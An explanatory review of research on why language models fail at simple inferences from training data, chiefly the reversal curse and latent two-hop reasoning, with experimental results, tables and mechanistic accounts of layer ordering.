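# Why language models miss simple inferences that follow from their training data

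## What counts as an inference that follows from training data?

A language model learns from a very large body of text, and much of what that text implies is never stated in it. A useful model therefore has to produce some of these implications, but models have done surprisingly badly with some very simple ones. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives what has become the standard example. Suppose a model's training text contains the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", and the name always comes before the description. The model may answer correctly when a user asks who Valentina Tereshkova was, but it fails when the user asks who the first woman to travel to space was, giving Tereshkova's name no higher a probability than a random name. A person who had learned the sentence would answer both questions without noticing any reasoning.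 Berglund and colleagues call this failure the reversal curse.

### What next-token training rewards

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in the example are autoregressive: they predict each token from the tokens before it and from nothing else. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, write the probability that such a model gives to a whole text as a product of these single predictions, one per token. Next-token training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that fix its predictions, so that the product rises for the texts in the training set. In practice developers minimise the negative logarithm of the product, called the loss, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

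loss = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave it based on all the tokens before it. A token given probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one given probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so tokens the model gave low probability affect training the most.

For the Tereshkova sentence, the sum includes a term for "first" after "Valentina Tereshkova was the", a term for "woman" after that, and so on to "space". The terms for the name measure only how well the model predicts a name at the start of a sentence. No term measures how well it predicts "Valentina Tereshkova" after "the first woman to travel to space was". The model might still learn the reverse, but only as a side effect, since the same weights serve both predictions and a change made for one might help the other.

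In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge and mostly unsorted collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set, sometimes with a different goal. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, describe a common method in which people rate a model's outputs for qualities such as helpfulness, brevity or truthfulness, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers adjust the first model to score well on them. Researchers who study missing inferences mostly just fine-tune the model on more text. They invent facts that can't have occurred in pretraining, write them in only one order, and then ask about them in the other. With real facts, nobody outside the developer knows which order appeared in the training data.

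### In the weights and in the prompt

A model can use a fact it learned in training or one stated in its prompt. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, yet may answer correctly once the prompt states that he lived from 1889 to 1977. Without the prompt, the model has to recover both dates from its weights before subtracting. With the prompt, it can read them. Reversal shows the same contrast without the arithmetic. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" into the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size they tried reversed it almost without error, so the models could make the inference but failed to apply it to what they had learned in training.

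Chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, puts facts the model learned in training into the text it predicts from. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that writes out its steps first writes that Swift was born in 1989, and then only has to recall who won that year (Camilo José Cela). A model that must answer at once has to find the year and use it inside the network, which Evans calls out-of-context reasoning. Definitions of the term vary. The strict one, which matters most here, is drawing a conclusion from facts that appeared in the model's training but not in its prompt.

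Written steps help less with the Tereshkova question. The model can recall each step of the Swift question in the order it learned, whereas the question about the first woman in space has only one step, which is the one the model is missing. Jeon and colleagues make the general point that chain of thought can help a model use evidence it already has, but doesn't guarantee that the model will recall a fact it learned in one direction when the question runs the other way. A model could still find the answer by listing women who have flown in space and recalling what it knows about each.

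Out-of-context reasoning does not always fail. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, an invented chatbot that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, even though the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

### Valid and invalid reversals

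Whether "B is A" follows from "A is B" depends on what "is" means in the sentence. In the Tereshkova case it states an identity, because the description picks out exactly one person, and that person is Tereshkova. Identity is symmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* notes that this follows from two more basic principles: everything is identical with itself, and if x = y then whatever is true of x is true of y. By the first principle, x has the property of being identical with x. If x = y, then by the second principle y has that property too, so y = x. A similar argument shows that if x = y and y = z, then x = z.

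The reversal is not valid if the description is "an astronaut." "Valentina Tereshkova is an astronaut" places her in a class, which implies only that some astronaut is Tereshkova, so a model that answers "Yuri Gagarin" when asked to name an astronaut is correct.

This ambiguity led some readers to defend the models. In the comments on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader argued that not reversing an "is" sentence is proper caution, since "Socrates is a man" doesn't make "man" another name for Socrates. Another replied that the choice of article distinguishes the two meanings, since "the composer" signals identity and "a man" signals membership. A third pointed out that even a description with "the" can be ambiguous. An early version of the abstract by Berglund and colleagues described Olaf Scholz as "the ninth Chancellor of Germany", but if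 you count from unification in 1871, the ninth is Friedrich Ebert.

The double meaning of "is" probably accounts for little of the reversal curse, although *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) attributes the curse to it. The invented facts in the original experiments used phrases such as "the composer of", which leave little ambiguity, and the models reversed the same sentences correctly when they appeared in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments that separate the order of the training text from the meaning of the relation, and attributes the failure mainly to order.

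Most relations aren't symmetric, so reversing them takes more than swapping the names. Jeon and colleagues state the general rule that if training presents "A stands in relation R to B", the valid reversal is "B stands in the inverse relation to A". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that if Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice. Similarly, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" implies that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. A model that swapped the names but kept the relation would wrongly conclude that Cruise is Pfeiffer's mother, so reversing every statement this way would be as much a defect as never reversing any. The inverse may also have several right answers. A person has one biological mother, but she may have four sons, and a fair test has to accept any of them.

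The statement "if an animal is a spaniel, it is a dog" implies "if it is not a dog, it is not a spaniel", a step called contraposition. It does not imply "if it is a dog, it is a spaniel" or the tempting "if it is not a spaniel, it is not a dog". Berglund and colleagues make this last mistake when they list relations for future study, pairing "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y". A test built on that pair would penalize a model for reasoning correctly.

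The Swift question adds chaining of two different relations. It is a two-hop question, which means that answering it requires joining two facts through a middle term the question doesn't name. This term, here the year 1989, is called the bridge entity. Neither fact needs reversing, so a model can fail for reasons unrelated to order.

### What a wrong answer can prove

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has drawn a conclusion. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model in their experiments might in some sense have inferred "B is A" and still not produce it, because training teaches it to predict what people would write, which isn't the same as what is true. They also worried that GPT-4 might fail to name celebrities' parents and children because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to withhold information about individuals, so they checked models without such fine-tuning.

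They also compared the probability the model assigns to the right name, given the description, with the probability it assigns to a random name from the same data. If the model had partly formed the inference, the right name would be more probable than the random one, even if some third name was the most probable. A null result on this test is therefore much more informative than a count of wrong answers.

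Shaki and colleagues object that producing A when given B is a different task from judging the sentence "B is A" to be true, and that the original experiments tested only the first. One can test judgement too. Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a statement: ask whether it is the case, add up the probability of every way of assenting ("yes", "sure") and of every way of dissenting, and compute

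credence = assent / (assent + dissent)

If "yes" and its equivalents get a probability of 0.3, "no" and its equivalents get 0.1, and the rest goes to evasions, the credence is 0.75. This measure can detect a fact that a model has learned but doesn't state unprompted. Its weakness for testing reversal is that the question has to contain both the name and the description. A model might answer "yes" because the name brings back the description in the order it learned, even if it can't produce the name from the description. Answering "yes" is therefore easier than producing the name, and the two tests can disagree without either being faulty.

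Correct answers need as much scrutiny, because the reverse sentence may have occurred in training. Evans admits that with ordinary facts one often can't tell reasoning from memory. A model can also reach a correct answer by association rather than logic. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces both sound and false conclusions from newly trained facts to a single mechanism, in which models link concepts whether or not they are causally related. An experimenter who checks only cases where the link holds would mistake this association for understanding.

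### How much one can ask of a text predictor

Berglund and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't rely on logic. People state the same fact in different orders. A document that opens by saying that Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may later call her "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". So in a large body of text, where "name is description" appears, the reversed statement is more likely to appear with the same name than with someone else's. A good learner would pick up this regularity from pretraining and, on meeting a new fact in one order, raise the probability of the other. It wouldn't need certainty, a representation of truth, or a concept of identity. By this weaker standard, a model that gives the right name no higher probability than a random one is falling short at predicting text, the task it was trained for.

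The stronger requirement is that a model should give high probability to the consequences of whatever it has learned. Akyürek and colleagues divide this into two properties. A model is coherent if the statements it gives high probability to are compatible with one another. It is complete if it gives high probability to Q whenever it gives high probability to P and P implies Q. A model with both properties would contain the deductive closure of its training set, meaning everything that follows from it. They observe that standard training raises the probability of the statements in the data, but not necessarily of their consequences.

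Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only pretraining need not be consistent, because its task is to match its data, and text from the internet contradicts itself. In their view, fine-tuning for truthfulness changes this, because truth then becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and contradictory states can't all be true. But the norm they defend is consistency, which doesn't require closure, meaning that the model also gets right whatever follows from what it has learned. If a model correctly answers who Tereshkova was but can't name the first woman in space, its knowledge is incomplete, but it hasn't contradicted itself.

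People don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs either, and philosophers have argued that they shouldn't. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) recalls Gilbert Harman's argument that most logical consequences of our beliefs are trivial, and that nobody should clutter their mind with them. By the same reasoning, a model needn't spell out endless implications in advance, but this doesn't excuse the Tereshkova failure, where someone has asked the question and the answer matters. Harman (1984) applies the worry about clutter only to explicit beliefs, and allows that a mind can hold many implicit ones without clutter. A reversal that a person can supply on request is plausibly an implicit belief. It is reasonable to expect a model to give a consequence when a question calls for it, or at least to assign it a somewhat higher probability.

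The table gives an example of each kind of inference. In each row, the model was trained on the statements in the middle column, and the test is whether it can produce the statement in the right column without any of the middle-column statements in its prompt.

| Inference | Learned in training | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space. | The first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova. |
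| Two-hop | Taylor Swift was born in 1989. Camilo José Cela won the 1989 Nobel Prize for literature. | Cela won the prize in the year Swift was born. |
| Comparison | Anna was born in 1950. Ben was born in 1960. | Anna is older than Ben. |
| Contraposition | If an animal is a spaniel, it is a dog. | If an animal is not a dog, it is not a spaniel. |
| Negation | Charlie Chaplin died in 1977. | Chaplin did not live in the twenty-first century. |
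| Class membership | Rex is a spaniel. All spaniels are dogs. | Rex is a dog. |

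## What happens when a model learns "A is B" and is asked about B?

For their main test of reversal, Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*, and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They intended each description to fit only one person.

### Thirty facts in each order

They divided the invented facts at random into three sets of 30. Every training sentence gave the name before the description in the name-first set and after it in the description-first set ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"). The both-orders set gave each fact in both orders, though never in the same document, and was used only for training. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, which made 900 documents for each one-order set and 1,800 for the both-orders set. Each document was a short sentence about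 a single celebrity.

After fine-tuning GPT-3 on all 3,600 documents, Berglund and colleagues asked it about every fact in the two one-order sets, using questions and unfinished sentences that hadn't appeared in training. The model always wrote its most probable next token, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), scored as follows.

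| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 50.0% (must produce the description) | 0.0% (must produce the name) |
| Description first | 96.7% (must produce the name) | 0.1% (must produce the description) |

The 50.0% partly reflects the scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two cells where the model had to produce a name. It gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the description had come before the name in training, and never when the name had come first. Both cases used the same kind of prompt and the same number of training sentences per person, but differed in the order of name and description.

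GPT-3's score of zero was worse than guessing. Picking at random among the 30 right names would have scored about 3.3%, so something was making the model less likely to give the right one. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a likely cause when they fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same data. They gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with the probabilities of three wrong ones. Chance would have been 25%, but accuracy was close to zero, because whatever the description was, the model always preferred names that had followed descriptions in training, which Daphne Barrington's never had.

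### Is the right name any more probable?

This tendency makes exact match a poor measure of what the model has learned about Barrington. Mentioning her film might make her name a thousand times more probable but still less probable than Hawthorne's. The likelihood test therefore compares the right name only with a random one.

For each of the 30 name-first facts, they gave the model ten prompts containing the description, took the log-probability of the correct name after each prompt, and averaged the ten. They did the same for a wrong name picked at random from the training data. One of their runs with the largest model gave these averages over the 30 facts:

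| Model | Correct name | Random name | p-value, t-test | p-value, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | −10.47 | −10.28 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability was about 28 in a million for the correct name and 34 in a million for the random one. The t-test compares the averages of the two sets of values, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their distributions. A p-value of 0.81 means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 81% of the time, so the run provides no evidence that the model had linked the film to its director.

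Berglund and colleagues made twelve of these comparisons, three for each of four model sizes, and none was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. In eleven of them, the random name did slightly better than the correct one. These eleven results aren't independent, because every run used the same facts, but the pattern makes it unlikely that the test narrowly missed a real advantage for the correct name. Thirty facts are too few to rule out a very small advantage.

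### Attempts to make the models reverse

An unlucky choice of training method could have caused this failure, so Berglund and colleagues tried several variations. Larger models did no better, as the twelve comparisons already suggest, with reverse performance flat from 350 million parameters to 175 billion. They also varied the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (the number of documents used for each update), testing 20 combinations on the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 on Llama-7b, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout.

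The main experiment included two of the attempts to overcome this failure. Each fact had 30 paraphrases because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that paraphrases help a model generalize from a fact. The both-orders set was meant to teach the model that a fact stated in one order in this material also appears in the other. GPT-3 didn't apply this pattern to the facts it had seen in only one order.

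More data didn't help either. With 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each, the training data grew to 40,000 documents. In a single run on this data, the smallest GPT-3 model produced the right name 99.9% of the time for description-first facts and 0.0% of the time for name-first facts.

They also tried prompt tuning on Llama-7b, which trains only a short string of numbers placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They trained on 30 wordings of the Barrington fact, all with her name first. Afterwards, the model was about as unlikely to give her name after a description of her as after descriptions of other people.

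The remaining attempt replaced statements with instructions. Berglund and colleagues took 1,100 questions with set answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" with the answer "Charlotte's Web". Some models learned from instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]". Others learned from "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", which puts the answer first. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included an example of the question followed by its answer. The researchers then tested whether the models would answer the other 100 questions as instructed.

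Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all scored above 80% when the instructions put the question first, and below 7% when they put the answer first. Even the few correct answers in the second case were probably guesses, since a model can sometimes be right by picking an answer from its training that suits the question.

This experiment is in one way stronger evidence than the one with celebrities. The both-orders set had only 30 facts, which may have been too few for a model to learn the habit of reversing. Here the answer-first models saw both the instruction and the behaviour it called for in 1,000 cases, and they still failed on the other 100. The double meaning of "is" can't explain the result either, since the instructions don't state identities.

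### Models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model fairly briefly, and it may store facts differently from pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. The name always came first, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

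The models learned these facts well when the data was varied enough. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, they answered forward questions, such as where Anya was born, with an average accuracy above 96%. Allen-Zhu and Li then asked the models to name the person from their attributes. In the hardest questions, they gave only a birth date, which several people might share, and asked for the full name. In the easiest, they gave all six attributes and asked for only the first name.

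They also trained the models on reverse questions, with correct answers, about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the test half was close to zero even for the easiest question, and it stayed there when training included both the biographies and the reverse questions from the beginning.

These results also bear on the habit that Lampinen and colleagues found, since a model that has never written a name after a description might fail for that reason alone. But Allen-Zhu and Li drew all first names from a list of 400, so each was the correct answer for about 125 of the 50,000 people in the practice half. The models had plenty of practice at writing these names in reply to these questions, but they lacked the link between the name and the particular person described.

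Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some of the attributes came before the first mention of the person's name. The models could therefore store the link and interpret the question. After the rewrite, though, the question followed the order of the training text, so it no longer tested reversal.

In one failed variation, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the full name at the start of every sentence, so that Anya's name appeared again straight after her birth date. The model still didn't learn to go from the date to the name, probably because it could copy the name from the previous sentence without using the date. If so, an ordinary document that names Tereshkova, describes her and then names her again may be less useful than it seems for teaching a model to go from the description to the name.

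The failure persisted with three model designs, with models about 5.5 times larger, and with up to five million people. All the models were small by commercial standards and learned by ordinary next-token training on artificial text. This kind of training didn't produce reversal under a wide range of conditions, but the experiments don't show what another kind of training might do. Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period" is therefore too strong.

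They also tested the 2023 version of GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. The gap is striking, but it is a less clear case of missing inference, because people also find it hard to recite memorized sequences backwards. Berglund and colleagues give the alphabet as an example, but add that they know of no human ordering effect as stark as the one in their experiments.

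GPT-4 did better with the Bible, where it could often supply the verse before a given one. It wrote out the verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with the new number. On the internet, verse numbers appear both before and after the text of verses, so GPT-4 could reach the preceding verse without recalling anything in reverse.

### Word order in pretrained models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) came closer than either group of experimenters to examining the pretraining of a large commercial-scale model. It used pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how a model's weights would change if one more copy of a given text were added to its training data. Researchers can use this to estimate how much the text would raise or lower the probability of a particular output.

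"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" looked for the training texts that most favoured "George Washington" as the completion of "The first President of the United States was", and found that the top texts consistently mentioned the office before the man. For a controlled test, it invented a first President of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much different sentences about him influenced the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that gave the office before the name had a high influence, even when the wording changed a good deal, while those that gave the name first had much less.

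The name-first sentences did retain some influence, but only by making the string "Zorald Pfaff" more probable in general, without connecting it to the presidency. When Grosse and colleagues deleted the office from these sentences, the influence didn't change. The likelihood test accounts for this effect by comparing the name with others from the same training data, because a general increase in probability gives the name no advantage over them.

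Translation showed a similar pattern. For a prompt that asked for a translation from English into Mandarin, most of the training texts with the highest influence had the English first. One example had an influence score of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the same sentences in the opposite order. The Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so adding the English after it made little difference.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. Influence functions describe small changes around the weights a model has at the end of training, so they could miss a larger reorganization earlier in training that taught the model to generalize across word orders. The calculations also covered only some of the model's layers and relied on several approximations. Still, the other experiments have different weaknesses. Berglund and colleagues observed real training, but only on a finished model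 and a few facts. Allen-Zhu and Li controlled all of the training but used artificial data. It would be odd for three such different methods to be wrong in the same direction.

### Replications on newer models

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result is hard to establish, because a setup they didn't try might succeed. Later work on newer models reproduced their result and also found a qualification to it.

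Lampinen and colleagues did find a case where fine-tuning alone produced reversals somewhat more often than chance. Besides the invented celebrities, they created 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on real ones but given nonsense names, and described them in 2,200 short articles. A model might read that "gruds are a type of abmes" and then be tested on whether abmes include gruds.

This probably isn't reversal in the strict sense, because related facts can support the same answer, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can associate eagles with birds through wings, without reversing the first sentence. It can't do this for Barrington, because the training data contains nothing else about her. Real facts usually have related facts, as the animal examples do, so testing with isolated invented facts may exaggerate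 how often the failure matters in practice, even if it measures the failure itself more cleanly.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, repeated the celebrity test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but also trained the model to output random names from the data without descriptions, so that it had some practice writing every name. Reversal still failed after ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained the model to reason at length before answering, it scored well above chance by proposing names and checking each against what it remembered. But the checks were unreliable, and the model still did far worse than when the facts were in its prompt.

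Practice at writing a name is therefore not enough, but it does seem to be necessary. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods on four reversal tests and found that a model answered reversed questions only if its training had explicitly required it to predict the entity that came first in the original statement.

These replications aren't fully independent, because Arslan Chaudhry is an author of all three papers and two of them reuse the celebrity data from 2023. Their agreement with Allen-Zhu and Li is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other, since Allen-Zhu and Li used different data and models.

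The gap between direct and reverse recall is smaller in tests on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But GPT-5 may have read many of those facts in both orders, as GPT-4 may have with celebrities and their parents.

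## Can a model combine two facts it learned from separate documents?

Unlike reversal, which involves a single fact, a two-hop question requires two, and a model may have learned them from documents that have only one entity in common. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, uses the example of the mother of the singer of "Superstition". If one training document says that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and another says that his mother is Lula Mae Hardaway, the two together give the answer. Wonder is the bridge entity, the one that connects the two facts, and neither fact has to be reversed.

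Models can usually combine two facts they learned from separate documents when they write out their steps. They have trouble with latent reasoning, where they must answer immediately and do any intermediate work inside the network.

### Measuring the combination

A model might answer a question about Wonder's mother incorrectly only because it never learned who she is. Researchers therefore ask about each fact separately and keep only the cases where the model knows both. If it answers the combined question correctly in 40 of 100 such cases, its two-hop accuracy is 40%. Ofir Press and colleagues (2023) called the remaining 60% the compositionality gap. They found a significant gap in several models, according to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024).

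This measure excludes cases where the model doesn't know the facts, but it still counts answers the model reached without combining them. John Lennon performed "Imagine" and was married to Yoko Ono, so many web pages mention both Ono and the song. A model can learn to associate the two and then name Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without identifying Lennon as the performer. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) look for such shortcuts in *Hopping Too Late* by deleting part of the question. If a model completes the nonsensical "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", they drop the question for that model.

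Deleting words can't detect every shortcut, because the model may have read the answer to the full question in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, checked the dataset of Press and colleagues against a training corpus. For 85% of the questions, the subject and the answer appeared together in the corpus. A correct answer on that dataset is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, although this co-occurrence doesn't prove that any model used the association.

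When Yang and colleagues tested models on questions chosen to avoid such shortcuts, GPT-4o answered 92.8% correctly with written steps and 7.6% without them. Accuracy varied widely by type of question. The best models of 2024 got more than 80% right when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. The Taylor Swift question has a year as its bridge, so it is the type those models almost always failed.

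### Two invented facts

Invented facts prevent shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They chose odd names so that each would be a single token. They then asked the model which city Russ's spouse was born in.

The experiment used four fine-tuned models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the single facts, always in separate documents. With 30 paraphrases of each item, the training data contained 68,580 question-answer pairs.

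On the 243 test chains, all four models recalled the single facts perfectly. They answered the two-hop questions well when they wrote out their steps, but no better than chance when they didn't. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss on the correct cities with the loss on the same cities shuffled among the questions, and found almost no difference at any point in training. On average, then, the models gave a correct answer, such as Showing for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, hardly more probability than a shuffled one. The corresponding likelihood test for reversal gave the same kind of null result.

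Accuracy rose above zero when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document. It stayed about as high when a few sentences about Russ and Hay's heights and hobbies separated the two facts. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated them, and it fell to chance with ten couples, although the loss on the correct answers was still better than chance. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model can succeed here without combining the facts. If "Showing" regularly comes after "Russ" in the same document, next-token training directly raises the probability of "Showing" given "Russ", so the model can answer without using Hay as an intermediate step.

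Their last experiment gives better evidence of latent reasoning. They taught Llama 3 8B an invented fact about an invented person, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on pretraining for the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language. There were 17 such datasets, each with about 20 invented facts, covering countries, programming languages and other topics. The average results were:

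| Question | Accuracy without written steps |
| --- | --- |
| The invented fact alone | over 99% |
| The natural fact alone | about 65% |
| Both combined | about 20% |

Since Llama recalled the natural fact only about two-thirds of the time, it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it could have combined. Balesni and colleagues argue that no shortcut could produce this result. Some names may have hinted slightly at the answer, as when Hassan-Virtanen, which includes a Finnish surname, is born in Finland, but a surname gives no clue to a favourite programming language. So a model of this size can combine facts it learned separately, though it fails completely when both facts are new. Balesni and colleagues found this contrast surprising and did not explain it.

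### The order of the layers

One explanation for two-hop failures is that the model finds the bridge entity too late to use it. The models in these experiments are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. The vectors pass once through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. Each layer updates each token's vector using the vectors of earlier tokens and the information stored in its own weights.

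Biran and colleagues traced this process in six models with between 6.9 and 70 billion parameters. To find out what a vector encodes, they copied it into a different prompt, one that leads the model to describe an entity, and read the description. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they found the following sequence:

1. In the early layers, the vector for "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon.
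2. In the middle layers, information about Lennon moves to the last token, "is".
3. In the later layers, the vector for "is" comes to encode Yoko Ono, and the model outputs her name.

On questions that the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 8 on average, and the answer at about layer 17.

Suppose layer 6 of the model stores the fact that Lennon was married to Ono. If someone asks for the spouse of John Lennon, his name is already in the question, and layer 6 can supply the answer. If someone asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 8. By then the computation has passed layer 6 and can't go back. The model has stored both facts, but it can't use the one about the marriage unless a later layer also stores it.

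Biran and colleagues give two kinds of evidence for this account, the first of which is how early the bridge entity appears in the model's layers. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it answered incorrectly. It appeared earlier for correct answers in four of the six models and slightly later in the other two, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

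The other is back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer, and ran the model from there, in effect giving it a second pass through layers it had already used. This repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which token's vector they moved. However, they counted a failure as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer worked. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such combinations, so some of the repairs may have been luck. The figures are best read as an upper limit on how often poor timing was the problem.

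The layer account also explains why writing out the steps helps. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text and enters the network again at the bottom layer, so it can then pass through the layers that store facts about him.

But the order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if a model stored facts at random depths, the two facts in a chain would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be about 50%, but in their experiments it was no better than chance. When they forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the marriages only into the lowest layers and the birthplaces only into the layers above, accuracy was still at chance.

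In another attempt, the researchers rewarded the model during training for encoding the bridge entity, Hay, at layer 10 when a question mentioned Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this for the chains it was trained on, but not for new ones. The researchers suspect the problem is the form in which the model encodes Hay. The model learns to produce Hay as an output from "Russ is married to Hay", but to take Hay as an input from "Hay was born in Showing", so a vector that works for one may not work for the other.

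### Practice with the second fact

Researchers can test this suspicion by training models from scratch, because they then know every sentence the models have seen. In *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on single facts and on some of the two-hop facts that follow from them. They kept training long after the models had fitted the data, because a model sometimes begins to generalize only then, which is known as grokking. According to Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), the models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the bridge entity had already served as a bridge in training, but otherwise failed, even though they knew both facts.

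In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this pattern and examined what causes it. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts about them, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop facts built from only 95% of the single facts, so the model saw the other 5% only on their own. The table gives the results on new two-hop questions for this standard model and for a looped one they tried afterwards.

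| First fact in the chain | Second fact in the chain | Standard model | Looped model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | perfect in the end | 100% |
| Seen only on its own | Used in two-hop training | improves late in training | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Seen only on its own | near chance | 97% |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | near chance | 84% |

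Whether the standard model can combine two facts depends on the second fact. The first can be one it has never combined with any other. Zhang and colleagues found that during training, the model came to represent a bridge entity the same way regardless of which fact had led to it. After that, replacing the entity's vector with its vector from a different fact didn't change the answer.

They explain the failures by arguing that training never required the model's upper layers to learn the step from Hay to Showing. When the model trains on "Hay was born in Showing" by itself, Hay's name is in the text, so the lower layers can retrieve the city and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In the question about Russ's spouse, the lower layers are used to identify her as Hay, which leaves the step from Hay to Showing to the upper layers.

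Two further experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did on single facts, as one would expect if those layers were only passing on a finished answer. The same kind of formula fitted much less well on two-hop questions. They then trained the upper layers further on the neglected 5% of facts, presenting the entities as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the two-hop questions the model had been failing rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions.

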